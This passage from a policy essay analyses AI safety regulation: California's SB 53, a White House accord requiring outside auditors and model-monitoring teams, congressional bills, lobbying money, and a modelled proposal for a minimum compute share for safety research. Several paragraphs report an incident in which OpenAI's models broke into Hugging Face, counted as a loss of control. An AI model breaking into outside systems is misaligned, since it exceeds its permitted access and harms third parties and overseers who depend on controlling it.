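The clearest change is in the companies' safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute observed in its 2026 index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller versions as American and European deadlines approached. OpenAI has said that it published one of these documents to explain how its practices fit the new laws. The timing suggests that the laws contributed, but models also became more dangerous during those months, and the companies might have revised their policies anyway. The institute added that the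 new frameworks sometimes lacked measurable limits, independent audits and a clear decision-maker.

Mistral is a counterexample. The French company came last in the index with a failing grade and had published no safety framework, although the AI Act applies to it and it signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025. However, the index does not measure legal compliance. It covers some things the act does not require, and the institute stopped collecting evidence two months before the European Commission could issue fines. Under the act, most of developers' risk documents also go to regulators, not to the public. Mistral may therefore be complying in full, which would mean that a company can obey the act and still give outsiders very little evidence of its safety work.

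SB 53 did not stop Anthropic from dropping its unconditional pledge to pause in February 2026, a month after the law took effect. The law holds a large developer to its own framework but lets it rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Publication makes weaker promises easier to spot, but the law also gives companies a reason to avoid strict ones, because continuing to train can break the law if a company promised to stop, but almost never if it promised only to "consider" stopping.

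SB 53 had its first big test when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The state said the incident fell below the threshold for a mandatory report (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the law, loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, said the governor should have signed his earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits. Under SB 53's threshold, companies don't have to report harmless accidents, which are the warnings researchers could learn most from.

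Opinions differ on how well California can check what companies tell it. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing California's SB 53, Ziosi (2026) describes a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify those claims, so the state has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi partly concedes this, concluding that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

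Whistleblowers may not fill the gap either. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the law's protections. The final text mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. An engineer without those duties who came across a hidden test result might not qualify.

Supporters of these laws see disclosure as a first step. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, considers it the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules could. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* praises the yearly updates and quarterly summaries for continuing oversight after a model's release. Disclosure can also help research that the law does not require. If every large developer had to report near misses in the same format,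 a university team could study which safeguards fail most often, which nobody outside the companies can do now.

### The accord and the bills before Congress

The federal government has so far relied on agreements with companies. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary system in which officials review frontier models. The terms are confidential, and in September a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked President Trump to publish them.

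On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed an accord with the White House that contained four commitments but no dates. The companies agreed to deadlines on 3 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company will do | Due by the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
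| Appoint an auditor from outside the company | December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Put basic internal standards for those controls into force | January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members review whether it is keeping to the accord | January 2027 |

The dates make the accord easier to check than the White House commitments of 2023, because each company is due to have an auditor by 31 December. But the accord remains voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. Each company also hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to keep its client happy.

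The accord is mostly about controlling models. The White House wants controls to ensure that models do not access digital systems "in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Such controls are relevant to the break-in at Hugging Face, but have little to do with bias or addiction. The new teams will monitor models, and a company could staff them with its existing safety researchers, which would leave it doing less research.

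Congress is considering stronger measures, but none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, liability, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
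| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval needed before a company can release an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

Only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties, and its one Republican sponsor is far from a majority. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the act on 19 November. The original FRONTIER Act of July had a Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, and would have set national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version.

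Hashim and colleagues favour the SAFE AI Act but consider timing its biggest problem. The commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028.

Amodei published his own legislative plan in November 2026, in the second part of his essay on pacing. He opposes a general pause but wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. He would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

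These plans focus on testing and blocking models, but they could also lead to more research. A company that cannot sell a model until it passes a test has a commercial reason to fund the research needed to pass, as drug companies do with clinical trials. But if the regulator tested only whether models could help with weapons and cyberattacks, companies would have no new reason to study how chatbots affect their heaviest users.

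### Evaluators and lawsuits

Outside testing has already led OpenAI to widen its internal monitoring. Cases like this are encouraging because the evaluators had no power to order a change, yet the company fixed the faults they found. Those faults were fixable, and an evaluator's influence is likely to be weaker when the remedy is to abandon a profitable model. Companies can also currently decide which evaluators to invite and what to show them, a problem that government evaluators with a legal right to stay would not have.

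Lawsuits cover some harms that the frontier laws omit. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. The attorneys general used consumer protection law and modelled their case on New Mexico's case against Meta. A state can bring such a case without a new AI law, and a court can order a company to hand over internal documents, as courts did with the tobacco industry.

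A lawsuit comes after the harm, and the threat of one can discourage research that would have revealed the harm earlier. Suppose a developer's staff want to study whether its chatbot makes depressed teenagers worse. If it does, the study may become the best evidence against the company in court, so a cautious lawyer might advise against starting it. Courts and lawmakers could reduce this incentive by penalising a company more for failing to investigate an obvious danger than for investigating it and acting promptly on the result.

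The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If the final text imposes liability without fault, Hugging Face would not have to prove, in a case like the break-in, that OpenAI designed its tests carelessly. California's lawmakers, by contrast, removed liability provisions from SB 53 before passing it, according to Winshell (2025) in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*.

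### Campaign money on both sides

Political donors are spending heavily to influence which of these rules survive. The best-funded opponent of regulation is Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot give money directly to candidates. It launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

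Leading the Future had spent only $28.4 million by mid-October 2026, according to Hashim and Irwin. It spent $8.2 million of that opposing Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Bores lost, but the winner later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future received no new donations in the third quarter, and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted.

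Supporters of regulation have spent more. AI safety groups and individual donors put $48 million into Democratic and Republican races this election cycle, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). The two totals are not strictly comparable, since one covers a single super PAC and the other covers a whole movement. Some of the safety money also comes from the industry. Public First, which Anthropic backs, gave a further $3 million to a super PAC supporting the congressional campaign of Wiener, who wrote SB 53.

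This money gives politicians who favour regulation some protection. One donor, Jacob Eliosoff, told Curi that he donated so that rich opponents would not frighten candidates into silence. But candidates who depend on money from either side may find it harder to judge a bill on its merits, and campaign spending produces no research by itself.

### A minimum share of compute for published research

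The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the US government require frontier developers to use a minimum share of their compute for safety research and publish the results. A company could instead donate the compute to nonprofits that do such research.

The group would start with a low minimum, such as 5 percent, so that little would go wrong if a company used all of it for capability research. Regulators would raise it to about 25 percent once the system seemed to advance safety without advancing capabilities much. Companies would then also have to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers. A company with 1,000 chips would have 700 for customers, 250 for published safety research and 50 for everything else, mainly capability research.

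The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very difficult to tell safety research from capability research, and the publication rule is meant to solve this problem. If a developer disguises work on a faster training method as safety research, it has to publish the method, so it pays for the chips and its rivals get the benefit. It would do better to use the compute for real safety research.

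Auditors would have a fairly simple job. They would work inside the company with access to the full records of what ran on the safety chips, and check that the company had published the results and code. The company could withhold material that regulators had exempted in advance, such as code that reveals how its models are built. Researchers who wanted to keep anything else private would have to ask the auditors, who would make sure that no progress on capabilities stayed secret.

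The proposal also addresses the spillover problem, because each developer would receive its rivals' published research in return for its own.

The proposal has substantial weaknesses, several of which the AI Futures Project admits. Strict publication rules could make the research less useful, because a company would be reluctant to use its real production code in an experiment it had to publish. Some safety research would also speed up capabilities. The group's calculations assume that the 25 percent of compute reserved for safety would help capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would. A compute minimum, like any measure based on chips, would also do little for interviews, legal research or long-term studies of users.

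The proposed starting level would require little change from at least one company. Anthropic estimated that 6 percent of its research compute went to safety in one week of July. Gan cites accounts in which Anthropic's paying customers used at most 27 to 38 percent of its compute spending. If the rest counts as research compute, the safety share was about 4 percent of Anthropic's total compute. A minimum of 5 percent would be slightly above that share, although Anthropic might have to publish more. A minimum of 25 percent would be about six times that share.

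A bill with a similar aim, SB 27, appeared in California on 7 December 2026. It would set minimum spending on safety and security and limit the share of compute that goes to AI research and development, Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *RTFB*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, write in *Analyzing SB 27* that the limits would begin in April 2027 for developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the previous year. Of the bills discussed here, SB 27 comes closest to making companies pay for the research this debate is about, but "safety and security" is a broad category, and a company might meet much of the minimum with guards, locks and monitoring software.

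### What a minimum might achieve, in Gan's model

Gan's model compares two ways of giving safety research more compute: taking it from customers or taking it from capability research. It starts from the split given earlier (50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers). It covers the 18 months in which a developer goes from AI that fully automates programming to AI that outperforms the best human experts in nearly everything.

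Safety research makes every later stage less dangerous. Half of the learning happens without any special compute, for example by watching how released models behave, and the other half depends on the safety share:

speed of safety learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

Gan caps customers' loss of service at 11.5 percent over the 18 months. Within that limit, customers could give up enough compute to raise the safety share to almost 15 percent for the whole period. By the formula, tripling the share this way speeds up learning by only about 36 percent.

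But small differences in the speed of learning add up. At the normal speed, each month of learning removes about 8 percent of the remaining danger at any given level of capability, leaving 21 percent after 18 months. At the higher speed, each month removes about 11 percent, leaving 12 percent after the same period.

Learning early protects the company for longer, so Gan finds that it should use more of the extra compute near the beginning. That timing produces the fall from 75 to 51 percent in the chance of catastrophe mentioned earlier. If the chance at full speed is only 25 percent, the same approach cuts it to 14 percent. These two results are more alike than they look. Gan calculates the chance of catastrophe from the danger accumulated over the whole period, *H*:

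chance of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)

Extra safety compute removes about half of the accumulated danger, *H*, in both cases. *H* falls from 1.39 to 0.71 in the more dangerous case and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the safer one.

Whether it is better to take the compute from customers or from capability research depends on how many of the research chips can serve customers after the 18 months. If all of them can, taking compute from customers yields about a third more safety for each unit of service they lose. If none can, taking it from capability research yields about a third more. Anthropic's filing gives some support to both assumptions. In it, the company describes its compute as a single pool that it can direct to any use, but also warns that it could be left with equipment poorly suited to its needs.

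All these results depend on assumptions that nobody has tested:

- The 75 percent chance of catastrophe comes from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and the 25 percent is Gan's lower case.
- Gan sets the value of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent.
- Safety knowledge does not go out of date as models improve, and the danger ends when the 18 months do.
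- The regulator can see how the company uses every chip and enforce the rules perfectly.
- The model includes only one company, which has no aims of its own.

The assumption about how well safety research works matters most for a legal minimum share. If more compute produced little useful knowledge, the minimum would cost customers something for almost no benefit. Gan varies many of the assumptions, including whether knowledge goes out of date, but a government cannot use the model to determine whether safety research works as well as assumed. The model is more useful for comparing ways to pay for safety research than for predicting how many catastrophes a rule would prevent.

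### Would stronger rules serve the companies?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term describes regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. AI companies could obtain rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow, or rules so weak that they barely affect established companies.

There is little evidence so far that the rules are expensive enough to shut out newcomers. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, the original FRONTIER Act varied its requirements by developer size, and SB 27 would limit research only at developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on it. A start-up with 50 employees would be exempt from most of these rules. A licensing system like the MONITOR Act's deserves more suspicion, because a company that already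 knows how to get approval has an advantage over one applying for the first time.

There is better evidence that companies have obtained weak rules. Winshell reports that technology industry lobbying weakened SB 53. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules, finds that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Sacks's charge is therefore a reason to distrust the rules that companies like, but not a reason to have no rules. Investors who finance Leading the Future also have a commercial interest, because they would benefit from fewer rules.

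Anthropic's lobbying shows why people question the motives behind companies' calls for regulation. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model (*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, 2026). After safety advocates criticized the draft, Anthropic said it would revise it (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). Amodei's November plan, with its power to block training, is considerably tougher than the bill Hashim described.

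Nobody outside the company can tell how far criticism caused that change. But the episode suggests that a practical way to deal with mixed motives is to judge the text of a proposal and ignore the speeches. A rule that lets the government stop Anthropic's next training run would bind the company whatever its leaders hoped to gain, while their sincerity would not rescue a rule that only sounds strict. Lawmakers can also publish drafts early so that critics without a commercial interest can find the weak points.

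### Can regulators keep up, and what about rivals abroad?

Regulators know less about frontier models than the companies do. The Carnegie guide acknowledges that developers have much of the relevant expertise, which is why SB 53 lets them design their own safety practices. Governments can hire some of the experts they lack. One of the guide's writers now works at California's emergency services office, which receives the companies' reports. But the companies are recruiting from the same small group. Another writer has since joined Anthropic, and one of the guide's advisers has joined OpenAI.

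A government with few experts can choose rules that are easier to check, such as a minimum share of compute. The AI Futures Project would ideally like a limit on risk itself, which several groups of outside assessors would estimate for each company. A company could then slow down only when its work was dangerous, or switch to a safer design. But assessors would have to make difficult judgements, companies would press them for low estimates, and a government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked. The project also warns that a limit on near-term risk might give companies too little reason to do long-term research. Rules on compute would be cruder but more predictable, and they make more sense as a first step.

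Some object that American rules would let China win. The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies lead by about four to eight months. If they stopped AI development altogether, it thinks Chinese companies would need about a year to catch up, because much of their progress comes from copying American models and methods. The United States could use that time to work on safety and speed up again if it was about to lose its lead. These figures are rough estimates from a group that wants AI development to slow down, and a government might not notice in time that its lead had gone.

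The objection is much weaker against a minimum for safety research than against a pause. In Gan's model, a company that takes all its extra safety compute from what it uses to serve customers reaches every level of capability on the same date as before. It loses some income, which in reality could leave it less money for chips. A company that already uses close to the minimum compute for safety would lose very little income.

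A legal minimum might also lead companies to do research only to comply. A developer could use its 250 chips to repeat a well-known test on hundreds of slightly different models and publish every result, which would satisfy the auditors without making anyone safer. Publication helps a little, because other researchers would see that the work was trivial and could embarrass the company. The AI Futures Project's plan to raise the minimum only if the research seems useful would help more.

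Letting someone other than the company choose the research would be more reliable. Under Britain's gambling levy, companies already pay for research while others choose the projects. The option to donate compute to nonprofits could work the same way in AI, provided the company did not also pick the nonprofits. A public research funder could allocate part of the compute by open competition and reserve a share for questions that developers have neglected. But an outside team studying dependence on chatbots would still need conversation records, and a minimum share of compute would not oblige a company to provide them.
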